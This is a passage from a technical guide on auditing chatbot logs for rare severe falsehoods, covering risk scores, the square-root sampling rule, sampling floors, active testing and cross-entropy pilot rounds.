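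The researchers compared methods by ROC AUC, which is how often a method scores a question that drew a wrong answer higher than one that drew a right answer. Chance gives 50%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best probe reached 86%, 82% and 75% on three sets of questions. Scoring by question length gave 50–60% across all five models, and asking the models how confident they were gave 48–61%. The probes require access to a model's internals, which outside auditors rarely have. The researchers tested only small models and short answers in English, and trained a separate probe for each model and set of questions.

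Even 86% is well below what the running example requires, which assumes the top-scoring 2% of queries contain 91% of the severe falsehoods. If scores followed bell curves of equal width, a predictor at 86% would put only about 29% of the severe falsehoods in its top 2%. Capturing 91% would take a predictor at about 99%.

A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A model that gives five different founding years for the same company is probably guessing. Semantic entropy, which is also used in active testing (a method for choosing what to label), groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. It can miss errors that the model repeats, because a wrong answer given every time looks like knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model gets right under some wordings from those that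 it gets wrong under all of them.

Quizzing the model on the underlying facts has a similar weakness. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions that required choosing between two scientists, and separately asked for the facts that would settle each choice. One Claude setup got both facts right for 76% of the questions. It chose wrongly on 19% of those and about 40% of the rest, so most of its errors were on questions where it had got both facts right.

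Generating repeated answers for every message in a large log also takes a lot of compute. The auditor can first draw a random sample of, say, 100,000 messages, score only those, and then draw the labelling sample from them. A message's chance of selection is the product of its chances at the two stages. But at the example's overall rate, 100,000 answers contain only about 11 severe falsehoods, so the relative standard error would be about 30% even if the labellers found all of them. With a million messages it would be about 10%, so the auditor may do better to score every message with a method that needs less compute.

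### Who does not complain

The auditor should raise the scores of queries similar to ones that have drawn complaints, but should never lower a query's score because similar queries have drawn none, since people who believe a falsehood seldom report it.

Braslavski and colleagues point out that users have trouble detecting factual errors because the answers look plausible and sound confident. The on-device model in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* was nearly 100% confident almost regardless of whether it was right. Experts miss errors too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology, which found invented references in 295 of them, even though specialists in the field had written and reviewed the papers.

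Some users can't complain or see no reason to. A patient who took a wrong dose may blame the illness, and one who died can't report anything. People who use the model through another company's app may have no button that sends a report to the developer. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to medical errors, though they are a good one in sport or programming, where users often notice mistakes quickly.

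### Combining the chance of error with severity

Most of this evidence concerns errors of any kind, not just serious ones. A risk score that predicted only errors would oversample questions such as the birth dates of obscure footballers, which models often get wrong without hurting anyone. Models will nearly always give the usual dose of a common painkiller correctly, but a mistake there could put someone in hospital.

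The failure probability splits into two parts:

r(x) = e(x) × g(x)

Here e(x) is the chance that the answer contains any falsehood, and g(x) is the chance that an answer with a falsehood contains a severe one. The auditor estimates each part separately and multiplies them to get the risk score. With invented numbers:

| Query | Chance of a falsehood | Chance that it is severe | Expected severe falsehoods per million answers |
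|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date of an obscure footballer | 40% | 1 in 100,000 | 4 |
| Polishing a cover letter | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Usual dose of a common painkiller | 2% | 25% | 5,000 |
| Dose of a rarely used drug in kidney disease | 10% | 50% | 50,000 |

The footballer query scores 20 times higher than the painkiller query on the chance of error alone, but the painkiller query's combined score is 1,250 times higher.

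Splitting the score also makes it easier to build. A random sample of 10,000 labeled answers contains only about one severe falsehood, but if 3% of answers contain an error of any kind, it has about 300 errors, enough to learn roughly which features predict them. So the auditor can estimate e(x) from data and ask experts for g(x). A pharmacist could say, for each medical topic, roughly what share of plausible mistakes would cross the severity threshold. A program can then sort queries by topic, as OpenAI's already does.

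Topic also makes the example's 2% group plausible. Dosage questions are easy to recognise, even though it is hard to predict which ones a model will get wrong. If nearly all severe falsehoods occur in a few recognisable topics, selecting queries by topic can concentrate them better than any published error predictor.

The experts should never set g(x) to zero, because even topics that seem harmless can include dangerous questions. For example, how long garlic keeps in oil is a cooking question, but a wrong answer can cause botulism. To estimate average harm, an auditor can replace g(x) with the average number of severity points for answers that contain a falsehood on that topic.

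The auditor can't multiply the effects of separate features as though they were unrelated. Founding-year questions are often about obscure museums, so multiplying the effects of obscurity and dates would count some of the same risk twice. A model fitted to the labelled errors can allow for the overlap.

### Giving every query a score

The sampling frame is the list of queries or answers from which the auditor draws. Every item on it needs a score, because the sampling probabilities come from the scores. Suppose the scoring program fails on 1% of a million messages, perhaps because they contain images or mix two languages, and the auditor drops those messages. If their severe-falsehood rate were 1 in 1,000, the audit would miss about 10 of the roughly 110 severe falsehoods in the example's log.

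How to fill in a missing score depends on why it is missing. If a server timed out, the failure gives no information about the query, and a typical score, like the one Pinterest gives new items, is a sensible choice. If the program found no page views because the subject has no Wikipedia page, the subject is probably obscure, and the query should get the score of the most obscure group. Braslavski and colleagues found over 426,000 rivers in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia, and fewer than 10% had an English Wikipedia page. Counting missing page views as zero risk would give the lowest scores to the subjects that models have the least information about. A query that names no subject, such as a request to shorten a paragraph, needs no obscurity score and can be scored on the other signals.

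The auditor should flag each filled-in score so that a later audit can check whether those queries fail more often than expected. The auditor should also save every score used in the draw. If the scoring program changes later, the weights must still come from the saved scores, because those determined each query's chance of selection.

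## Setting the sampling probabilities

A risk score ranks queries, but the auditor still has to decide how often to sample each one. If one query is 100 times as likely as another to draw a severe falsehood, the auditor could sample it 100, ten, or two times as often. The weighted estimate is right on average in every case, but the choice affects how much it varies from one audit to the next. A poor choice can cancel the entire benefit of using the risk score.

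### The variance of the weighted estimate

The variance of an estimate is the square of its standard error. For a single draw, it equals the average of the squared weighted label minus the square of its average, which is μ. The label y is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the average of the square is

E[w² y²] = Σ q(x) × (p(x) / q(x))² × r(x) = Σ p(x)² r(x) / q(x).

Averaging n independent draws divides the variance by n:

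variance = (1/n) × [Σ p(x)² r(x) / q(x) − μ²].

If the auditor samples at random, q equals p and the sum equals μ, so the formula reduces to μ(1 − μ)/n, the variance for an ordinary random sample.

Only the sum depends on the design. Each query contributes one term, with q(x) in the denominator, so a query that can fail contributes a lot if the auditor hardly ever samples it. The auditor has a fixed amount of probability to share out, since the q(x) must add up to 1. Raising q(x) slightly shrinks that query's term at a rate of p(x)² r(x) / q(x)². If this rate is higher for one query than for another, moving some probability to the first query reduces the total. In the best design no such move helps, so the rate is the same for every query. That happens when

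q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √r(x).

Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, prove a general version of this rule. They applied it to wind turbine reliability, where a simulator can give different results for the same weather, much as a chatbot can give different answers to the same query. The smallest variance any choice of q can achieve is (1/n) × [(Σ p(x) √r(x))² − μ²].

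The square root compresses the differences between queries. In the earlier table of invented scores, the question about a rare drug in kidney disease scored 500,000 times as high as the request to polish a cover letter. The square root of 500,000 is about 700, so the auditor should sample the drug question about 700 times as often as the cover letter request, relative to how often each occurs in real use.

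To estimate average harm from severity points, the auditor replaces r(x) with the mean of the squared points. A topic with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a 100-point falsehood should then be sampled at the same rate as one with a 1 in 100 chance of a 10-point falsehood, even though the second causes ten times as much harm on average.

### Why sampling in proportion to risk gains nothing

If every query has some chance of failing, making q(x) proportional to p(x) × r(x) gives the same variance as a random sample, even though each query's share of the labels then matches its share of the severe falsehoods. Substituting q(x) = p(x) r(x) / μ into the sum turns each term into μ p(x). These terms add up to μ, so the variance is μ(1 − μ)/n.

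The proportional rule is common in the literature because it is perfect in a special case. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, note that it reduces the variance to zero when the quantity being averaged is a fixed, non-negative function of x. For yes/no outcomes, that means each query either always fails or never does. Then r(x) is 0 or 1, which is its own square root, and the two rules coincide. (They also coincide when all the queries that can fail are equally likely to do so.)

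Papers on language models sometimes apply the rule to answers that vary. Kim and colleagues state that the proportional rule minimises variance. They also had each model answer a question up to 24 times and took a majority vote, which moves r(x) closer to 0 or 1. On one family of problems, their method needed 3.7 times fewer model runs than random sampling when each vote used four answers, and 16.4 times fewer when it used 16. They warn that it may work less well without voting. A chatbot's user gets a single answer, so an auditor who graded majority votes would measure a different rate from the one users encounter.

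Sampling in proportion to √r(x) rather than r(x) is still better when the answers are already in a log. Each logged answer is either false or not, but the auditor doesn't know which before labelling it, so r(x) is the probability that it is false given what the auditor does know. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about unknown errors in general and recommends sampling in proportion to the root-mean-square of the predicted error instead of its average. For a yes/no label, the root-mean-square is √r(x).

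### The example under four designs

With two groups, the auditor only has to choose the flagged group's share of the 10,000 labels.

| | Random sample | Even split | Square-root rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labels on flagged queries | 2% | 50% | 31% | 91% |
| Weight of a flagged result | 1 | 0.04 | 0.064 | 0.022 |
| Weight of an unflagged result | 1 | 1.96 | 1.43 | 10.98 |
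| Severe falsehoods expected in the sample | 1.1 | 25 | 16 | 46 |
| Relative standard error | 95% | 44% | 41% | 95% |
| Labels needed for a 10% error | 911,000 | 192,000 | 169,000 | 911,000 |

The proportional rule finds the largest number of severe falsehoods, but its estimate is tied for the least precise. It assigns only 893 labels to unflagged queries, so a single severe falsehood found among them would add about 11 per 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the true rate of 1.098. That happens in about 1% of audits. In the other 99%, the estimate is usually between 0.7 and 1.3 per 10,000.

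Accepting that 1% risk does not guarantee a good estimate the rest of the time, because the typical estimate is close only if the unflagged group holds few of the severe falsehoods, and the auditor doesn't know that in advance. If the unflagged rate were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the overall rate would be 1.98 per 10,000. Yet 893 unflagged labels would still include no severe falsehoods in 91% of audits, and in those audits the auditor would report about half the true rate with a misleadingly small spread.

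The square-root rule is also much less sensitive to bad guesses. The auditor has to estimate both groups' rates before sampling, and the unflagged group's rate is harder to guess. If the auditor guesses 1 in a million for that group, a tenth of the true rate, the square-root rule puts 59% of the labels on flagged queries and the relative standard error rises from 41% to 47%. With the same guess, the proportional rule puts 99% of the labels on flagged queries and the relative standard error rises to 287%, three times that of a random sample.

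Splits near the best one give similar precision. Putting anywhere from 20% to 50% of the labels on flagged queries results in a relative standard error of 41–44%, so an auditor with only a rough idea of the rates could split the labels evenly.

### How the unflagged group limits the gain

Even the best split needs about 169,000 labels to bring the relative standard error down to 10%. That is about a fifth of what a random sample would need, but nearly 17 times the auditor's budget.

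Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. In the even split, that group contains 9% of the severe falsehoods but contributes 83% of the variance. If unflagged queries never produced severe falsehoods, the auditor could spend all 10,000 labels on flagged queries, find about 50 severe falsehoods and have a relative standard error of 14%. Having to estimate the unflagged 9% as well raises that error to 41%.

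The unflagged group limits how much any choice of probabilities can help. Suppose the auditor knew the flagged group's rate exactly and used every label on the unflagged group. The relative standard error would still be 28% with 10,000 labels, and bringing it down to 10% would take about 80,000. That is roughly 9% of the 911,000 labels that random sampling would require, because the unflagged group contains 9% of the severe falsehoods. Oversampling on this risk score can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of 11 at most, and by about 5 in practice. To do much better, the auditor needs a score that leaves fewer severe falsehoods in the unflagged group.

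### The sampling floor

The two-group example is a favorable case for the auditor, since every unflagged query has the same sampling rate and a moderate weight. A score that varies from query to query can make the estimate much less reliable, because the score may be nearly zero for a query that is actually dangerous.

Suppose food preservation questions, like the one about garlic in oil, make up 0.1% of real use, and their chance of a severe falsehood is one in a billion according to the score but actually 1 in 1,000. They would account for less than 1% of all severe falsehoods. But under the square-root rule, the auditor would sample them so rarely that each sampled question would have a weight of about 143. One severe falsehood among them would add 143 per 10,000 to the estimate. The audit's relative standard error would rise from 41% to 115%, higher than a random sample's.

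The standard protection is to draw part of the sample from the target population itself. If q₀ is the distribution that the risk score suggests, the auditor samples from

q(x) = λ p(x) + (1 − λ) q₀(x),

where λ is the sampling floor, the share of the sample that ignores the score. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. Since q(x) can never fall below λ p(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. With a floor of 10%, the food questions have a weight of about 9 instead of 143, and the relative standard error falls to 49%.

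The floor also limits the variance. Every weight p(x)/q(x) is at most 1/λ, so the sum in the variance formula is at most μ/λ, and

variance ≤ (1/n) × [μ/λ − μ²].

He and Owen give this bound in an equivalent form and credit it to work from 1988. For rare events the μ² term is negligible, so the variance is at most about 1/λ times that of a random sample of the same size. With a 10% floor and 10,000 labels, an auditor's estimate therefore has at most about the variance of one from a random sample of 1,000, however misleading the score.

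In the two-group example, a modest floor costs almost nothing if the design was already good, and it repairs much of the damage if the auditor used the proportional rule:

| Floor λ | Largest possible weight | Relative standard error, square-root rule | Relative standard error, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 41% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 41% | 68% |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 44% | 43% |
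| 1 (random sample) | 1 | 95% | 95% |

The bound doesn't help in choosing λ because, as *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out, it is tightest at λ = 1, where the design is a simple random sample and the risk score has no effect. The right λ depends on how much the auditor trusts the score. In the analysis of a learned proposal in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026), one term is proportional to a measure of the learned distribution's error and grows as the floor shrinks, while another grows with the floor. The floor should therefore be higher for an untested score than for one that has predicted well in earlier audits.

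Kim and colleagues tried floors of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and found broadly similar savings over random sampling in most of their tests. The largest saving, however, fell from 156-fold with a floor of 0.1 to 85-fold and 83-fold with the higher floors. When a proposal finds failures that efficiently, each query drawn from the ordinary population instead makes the estimate less precise. A higher floor would reduce precision less in a chatbot audit, because no published risk score for falsehoods finds failures nearly as efficiently.

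With a floor of 10%, the auditor can draw exactly 1,000 queries at random from real use and 9,000 from q₀, instead of leaving the mix to chance. He and Owen show that fixing the numbers can reduce the variance and never increases it. The auditor then gives every sampled query the weight p(x)/q(x) from the combined formula, whichever part of the sample it came from. The auditor can also use the 1,000 random queries to check the risk score. At the 3% error rate assumed earlier, about 30 of them will lead to a false statement of some kind, and the auditor can see whether the score rated those queries higher than the rest.

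A floor limits how badly an unexpected finding can distort the estimate, but it doesn't make such a finding likely. With λ at 10%, the 10,000 labels would include about one food-preservation question, so nearly every audit would still miss the severe falsehoods on that topic.

### Active testing on language models

Researchers in machine learning study the same problem under the name active testing. To correct for the uneven choice of items, they usually use the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. It applies when the auditor draws items one at a time from a fixed pool without putting them back, and can change the probabilities between draws. With N items in the pool and a budget of M labels, the item picked at draw m gets the weight

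v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1],

where q is the chance that the item had of being picked at that draw. There are N − m + 1 items left at that point, so under random picking q is 1/(N − m + 1), the square bracket is zero and the weight is 1. When the pool is much larger than the budget, the fraction in front is close to 1 and v is nearly the ordinary importance weight. An item that was ten times as likely to be picked as it would have been at random gets a weight of about 0.1.

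Active testing needs a guess at where the target model will go wrong, which usually comes from a surrogate model. The surrogate takes less compute to run, and its uncertainty is used in place of the target model's. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) built a surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, then favoured items on which the surrogate and the target model disagreed. Its main tests covered four text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether a forum post is hate speech, with versions of Llama 2 as the targets.

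Across these settings, the median squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling, roughly the reduction an auditor would get from 50% more labels. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion. On MMLU, a harder multiple-choice test, active testing still beat random sampling in most cases, though not in the hardest.

On the film reviews, active testing did badly when the large model was both surrogate and target, and the researchers traced this to errors in the dataset's labels. Of the 45 reviews on which the target seemed most wrong, 75% were mislabelled. Both models had classified these reviews sensibly and agreed with each other, so the design gave the reviews little chance of selection. When one did enter the sample, its wrong label counted as a large error, and the weight multiplied that error. Active testing worked again once the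 researchers removed the suspect items. The same problem arises in an audit when a labeller wrongly marks an unflagged answer as a severe falsehood.

### When weighting by uncertainty fails

In classification, a surrogate can assign a probability to each answer on a short list. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the approach carries over to models that write out their answers. They used four sets of academic and visual questions, with models from the Qwen family and GPT-5.4 as targets. They kept the LURE weights but replaced the surrogate's uncertainty about a label with its average uncertainty over the words it wrote. This did no better than random sampling on any of the four sets.

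The measure of uncertainty was part of the problem. A model may be sure of the answer but unsure whether to write "Paris" or "the city of Paris", so uncertainty over words overstates uncertainty over facts. Modern models are also overconfident, so most of the uncertainty scores fall in a narrow, low range.

Semantic entropy solves the wording problem because it groups repeated answers by meaning. Liu and colleagues had the surrogate answer each question ten times. The semantic entropy is −Σ P(c) log P(c), where P(c) is the share of answers in group c. It is zero when all ten answers agree, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.3 when all ten differ in meaning.

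LURE still failed to beat random sampling after the switch to semantic entropy, and Liu and colleagues attributed the failure to its weights. The surrogate was sometimes confident about questions on which the target was not, so the design sampled those questions very rarely and gave them very large weights. Suppose a question has one-hundredth of the average chance of selection, and the target gets it wrong. In a sample of 100 labels, that one error has a weight of 100 and raises the estimated error rate by 100 percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that such mismatches were systematic, so a few of them could dominate the estimate.

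The usual measures of an estimator's accuracy may not reveal a related problem. *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) repeatedly estimated the accuracy of a text classifier that was right 69.5% of the time. With 60 to 100 labels, active testing overestimated the accuracy on average, but the root-mean-square error stayed almost flat and did not reveal the drift. Missing a few rare, heavily weighted errors in most runs would produce that pattern, though other faults could too.

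### Grouping instead of weighting each item

Liu and colleagues then stopped giving each question its own probability. They put all the questions with zero semantic entropy in one group and divided the rest by semantic entropy into four groups of equal size. They sampled at random within each group and combined the groups' error rates, weighted by group size, as the auditor does with flagged and unflagged queries.

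Liu and colleagues divided the labels between groups by adapting Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics that gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For a yes/no label with failure rate r, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)), which is almost exactly √r when failures are rare, so this is the square-root rule again. The true standard deviations are unknown before labelling, so they estimated them from how often the surrogate's ten answers agreed, and added 0.75 to each estimate.

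This grouped design matched the precision of random sampling with 22.9% fewer labels on average. The savings ranged from 15% on the visual questions to 28% on a general knowledge test, where 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 randomly sampled ones.

The constant helps explain why the method was safe. The estimated standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, so a group's sampling rate can vary only between 0.75 and 1.25 on the same scale. This creates a sampling floor, since every question is sampled at 60% of the average rate or more, and no weight exceeds about 1.7. As a result, a surrogate that misjudges a question can do little harm, but even a good surrogate can improve the estimate only a little.

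However, the rarity of the errors matters more. In one set of tests, Liu and colleagues compared their allocation with an ideal one based on the true standard deviations, which a real auditor would not know. The ideal allocation cut the squared error by 17% relative to random sampling, and theirs cut it by 16%. Errors are common on these tests, which leaves little to gain from a better allocation. If half the questions have an error rate of 10% and the other half 40%, their standard deviations are 0.30 and 0.49, and the best allocation reduces the variance by only 17%. In the running example, the two groups' error rates differ by a factor of 500, and the best allocation reduces the variance by 81%.

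Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, found larger gains where errors were rarer. They grouped items and sampled likely errors more often within each group. On a handwriting recognition task with a 1% error rate, 100 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 900 random ones. On an image task with a 19% error rate, 750 labels were only as useful as about 1,200 random ones.

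Adding the groups can also help when the classifier's score works poorly alone. On a breast cancer dataset, sampling by score alone was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, and adding the groups raised this to 1.65. But on a small set of handwritten digits, adding the groups lowered the efficiency from 3.44 to 2.20.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro gave each group labels in proportion to its size, because a group's variance is unknown before labeling. Doing the same with the flagged and unflagged groups would put only 200 labels on flagged queries, the same number as a random sample would on average. For rare falsehoods, the auditor has to sample the groups at different rates, even if those rates can only be guesses.

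None of these experiments involved failures as rare as 1 in 10,000 or answers as long as a chatbot's. Liu and colleagues used only questions whose answers a program could check, because errors in grading open-ended answers would have made it hard to tell how well the sampling worked.

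## Finding failure-prone queries through pilot rounds and search

The designs so far need a risk score that separates risky queries from the rest before labelling starts. For a new model or an unfamiliar subject, the auditor may not have one. The auditor can instead label a small pilot round, see which queries the model failed on, and sample more queries like them in the next round.

### The cross-entropy method, step by step

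Reliability engineers often organise such rounds with the cross-entropy method. It starts from the distribution that queries would follow if the auditor kept only those that fail, which is ideal when each query either always fails or never does. Nobody can sample from this distribution directly because, as *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) points out, calculating it requires the failure probability that the auditor is trying to estimate. The method instead takes a family of distributions that are easy to sample from and looks for the member closest to the ideal one. It measures closeness by the cross-entropy, −Σ q*(x) log q(x), where q* is the ideal distribution and q the candidate, which is smallest when the two match.

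Kim and colleagues applied the method to school mathematics problems with blanks in them. In one template, a juggler has some number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, and a fraction of the golf balls are blue. The second fraction can take 31 values. The proposal distribution is a separate list of probabilities for each blank, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems from the current proposal. In the first round this is the original distribution, so each fraction has a chance of 1 in 31, or 3.2%.
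2. Run the model on each problem and keep only the problems it gets wrong.
3. Give each failure its importance weight, p/q, using the proposal that produced it.
4. For each value of each blank, set the new probability to that value's share of the failures' total weight.
5. Smooth the change by mixing 10% of the new probabilities with 90% of the old ones.
6. Repeat for ten rounds, then add a sampling floor.
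7. Draw the final sample and average its weighted labels.

One of the models, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, made 82% of its errors on this template when the second fraction was 2/7. If the first round reflects that share, step 4 raises the probability of 2/7 from 3.2% to 82%, and smoothing reduces it to 11%. The second round then finds failures with 2/7 about 3.4 times as often as the first. Weighting these failures by 0.29 keeps their share of the total near 82%; otherwise it would rise to about 94% because the auditor sampled 2/7 more often. If every round went the same way, the probability of 2/7 would reach 55% after ten rounds, or 49% with a floor of 10%.

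A chatbot auditor would replace the blanks with query features, such as topic, language and whether the query asks for a number. Unlike the blanks, these features are not independent in real use, so the auditor can't multiply their probabilities to get p(x). It is easier to give each message in the log a multiplier for each feature, multiply those together, and divide by the sum of these products over the whole log.

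### What Kim and colleagues found

The experiment covered nine templates, with about 100,000 problems each, and three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers from each model to every problem. They simulated audits by drawing K of the stored answers at a time and taking a majority vote, counting ties as failures.

The failures clustered heavily. Besides the juggling case, 86% of Qwen's errors on a template about sugar and water came when the recipe used one part water, one of 15 possible values. Qwen kept converting the cup of water into 16 teaspoons, which the problem didn't ask for. On a template about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's errors came when the field measured 35 units, and Gemini repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

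The saving is the number of problems random sampling needs divided by the number the learned proposal needs for a confidence interval of the same width. The table gives some results with a floor of 10%.

| Model and template | Saving, K = 4 | Saving, K = 8 | Saving, K = 16 | Failure rate, K = 4 | Failure rate, K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, fruit harvest | 1.1× | 2.8× | 156× | 0.87% | 0.10% |
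| Gemini, fish lengths | 0.96× | 4.1× | 5.3× | 0.27% | 0.03% |
| Gemini, popcorn | 1.1× | 0.99× | 1.0× | 5.5% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sugar and water | 2.2× | 3.7× | 6.9× | 0.30% | 0.02% |

Most of the savings were between 1- and 10-fold, so the 156-fold saving is far from typical. On the popcorn template, Gemini's errors were spread widely over the possible values, and the learned proposal was no better than random sampling at any K.

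The reported savings are also somewhat optimistic. Kim and colleagues tried pilot rounds of 500 to 100,000 problems and reported the best trade-off between labels and precision for each case, leaving out settings whose confidence intervals missed the truth too often or too rarely. An auditor must choose the pilot size beforehand and would probably save less. The count includes the pilot rounds, but it treats each problem as one run whatever the value of K, so the 156-fold saving is in problems that each need 16 answers.

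The estimates were precise enough to separate models that look equally good on ordinary tests. On the fish template with 16 votes, gpt-oss failed 0.025% of the time, Gemini 0.033% and Qwen 0.061%.

Kim and colleagues tested only small models and warn that their method may gain little when errors are diffuse. Chatbot audits also differ from their experiment, where the templates have a known list of blanks and a known distribution, and a computer marks the answers. Nobody has such a list for everything that people ask a chatbot, and labels, which were free in the experiment, are the main cost of an audit. The errors may also cluster differently. One model may always misconvert cups of water, while another that has only partly learned a drug's dose may give a different wrong number each time.

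### Why savings tend to grow with more votes

The square-root rule explains most of the pattern. Suppose 1% of problems are hard, and the model fails each of them 70% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time. The best design samples a hard problem only √(0.7/0.001), or about 26, times as often as an easy one. Easy problems are 99 times as common, so they still make up 79% of the sample. An auditor would need to know which problems were hard to match this design, and even it still needs about a fifth as many problems as random sampling.

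With a majority vote over 16 answers, the model fails a hard problem 97% of the time if the wrong answers agree with one another, and it almost never fails an easy one. If the auditor could identify the hard problems exactly, the best design would draw almost the whole sample from that 1% and cut the number of problems needed by a factor of more than 1,000. The reduction is smaller in practice because real proposal distributions identify hard problems much less exactly.

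Gemini's results on the fruit template fit this explanation. Its failure rate fell by nearly 90% as K rose from 4 to 16, so most of the errors at K = 4 were sporadic. The errors that remained after voting were concentrated on a few problems. Voting can't help when the consistent errors are spread out across problems, as on the popcorn template.

### Why the auditor should not let the method converge

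The cross-entropy update sets each query group's share of the sample equal to its share of the failures. This is the proportional rule, so in the running example even a perfectly converged proposal would give an estimate no more precise than a random sample's, with a relative standard error of 95%.

The auditor can fix this by estimating each group's failure rate from the pilot and applying the square-root rule to those estimates, which puts 31% of the labels on flagged queries in the example. Stopping early also works, though somewhat by accident. If each round found the average mix of failures, ten rounds with the smoothing and floor that Kim and colleagues used would leave the flagged share at about 54% and the relative standard error at about 45%.

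*Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018) adapts the cross-entropy method to simulators that can give different results for the same input. It replaces the pass/fail marker in the update with a function of each input's failure probability, which gives inputs that seldom fail more than a proportional share of the samples. In tests on wind turbines, the results were comparable to those from a carefully built surrogate model, which required engineering work and could make the estimate much worse if built poorly.

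### When the first round finds no failures

If a pilot round finds no failures, the auditor has no basis for updating the proposal. The algorithm that Kim and colleagues used keeps the old proposal and tries again. They also dropped nine of their 27 pairs of model and template from the comparison because none of the 100,000 problems produced a failure. Their savings therefore come from cases where failures were common enough to find.

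In the running example, a pilot round of 1,000 random labels has a 90% chance of finding no severe falsehoods. Ten such rounds would use up the whole budget, and in a third of audits they would find none, leaving the auditor with the initial proposal.

The standard remedy is to start with an easier target. *Rare Events via Cross-Entropy Population Monte Carlo* (2021) describes a version in which the researcher ranks each round's results by how close they came to failure, updates the proposal on the top few percent, and raises the threshold until it reaches the real one. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) use a gradual scale instead of a cut-off, so that every result in the round contributes to the update.

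An auditor could first look for errors of any kind, then for errors that could cause some harm, and finally for severe ones. If 3% of answers contain an error, labeling 1,000 answers will turn up about 30. But this works only if mild errors occur in the same kinds of query as severe ones. Suppose questions about obscure footballers make up 1% of use and get wrong answers 40% of the time. They would account for 4 of the 30 errors, so before smoothing, the next round would sample them at about 13 times their share of use, even though almost none of those errors could hurt anyone. To prevent this, the auditor can multiply each error's weight by the experts' estimate of how likely an error on that topic is to be severe.

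A model could instead label the pilot rounds, leaving experts to label only the final sample. Mistakes in the pilot labels make the proposal worse but don't bias the estimate, as long as the final labels are sound and the final proposal gives every query some chance of being sampled. The model could label 100,000 answers, which would contain about 11 severe falsehoods. But if it also wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 sound answers, the 11 would be mixed with about 100 false alarms, and the proposal would mostly reflect the labelling model's errors.

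### When the proposal settles on the first cluster

Step 4 assigns zero probability to any value that doesn't appear among the failures. Suppose severe falsehoods occur in questions about drug doses and food preservation, but the first round happens to find only dose errors. The update then moves labels away from food questions, so the next round is even less likely to find the errors there.

Smoothing slows this down. With the experiment's settings, a value that never appears in a failure keeps 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its original probability after ten rounds. But the method multiplies the probabilities of the separate blanks, so a problem with three such values keeps only 4% of its original probability, and a failure on that problem would have a weight of about 24. A floor of 10% cuts that weight to about 7.

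Treating the blanks separately causes another problem when failures depend on combinations. If a model fails on 35 × 43 and on 20 × 57, the method raises the probability of all four numbers, and about half the extra sampling goes to 35 × 57 and 20 × 43, which the model may get right. Cao and Choe instead use a mixture of several distributions, so that each can cover its own cluster of failures. Their method must also select the number of clusters. Gao and Karniadakis start with 20, and their algorithm removes the unneeded ones.

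Gao and Karniadakis also reserve part of each round's sample for a much more widely spread distribution, and shrink that part as the rounds go on. In their engineering tests, this was more accurate and stable than the usual method and took less computing. A chatbot auditor could similarly reserve perhaps 50% of the first round, when the proposal rests on only a few failures, and reduce that to 10% or 20% later.

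### Reusing the pilot labels

Expert labels are expensive, so the auditor will want to count the pilot results in the final estimate. The auditor can do this if each label gets the weight from the round in which its query was drawn. Each round's estimate is then right on average, whatever the earlier rounds found, and so is an average of the rounds.

Suppose the auditor labels 5,000 random queries and then 5,000 more, half from the flagged group and half from the unflagged group. A flagged query has a weight of 1 in the first round and 0.04 in the second. An auditor who applied the second round's weights to all 10,000 labels would report 0.67 severe falsehoods per 10,000 on average, instead of 1.098. Kim and colleagues also reuse their pilot draws, but their estimation formula covers only one proposal distribution, so an auditor who copies it has to change the weights for the earlier rounds.

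Even with correct weights, combining the pilot with the second round can make the estimate less precise. In this example, the relative standard error is 135% for the random pilot round alone and 62% for the second round, which uses the even split. Averaging the two estimates equally gives 74%, which is worse than discarding the pilot labels. Giving the second round an 80% share of the average lowers the error to 56%. The auditor should fix the shares before seeing the results, because choosing them after seeing which round's estimate was higher can bias the combined estimate.

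### Searching for failing inputs

Researchers with access to a model's internals can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a pilot. In the experiment described earlier, Wu and Hilton searched for inputs that would make a very small model produce a particular token. They used eight kinds of input, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code and shouted English.

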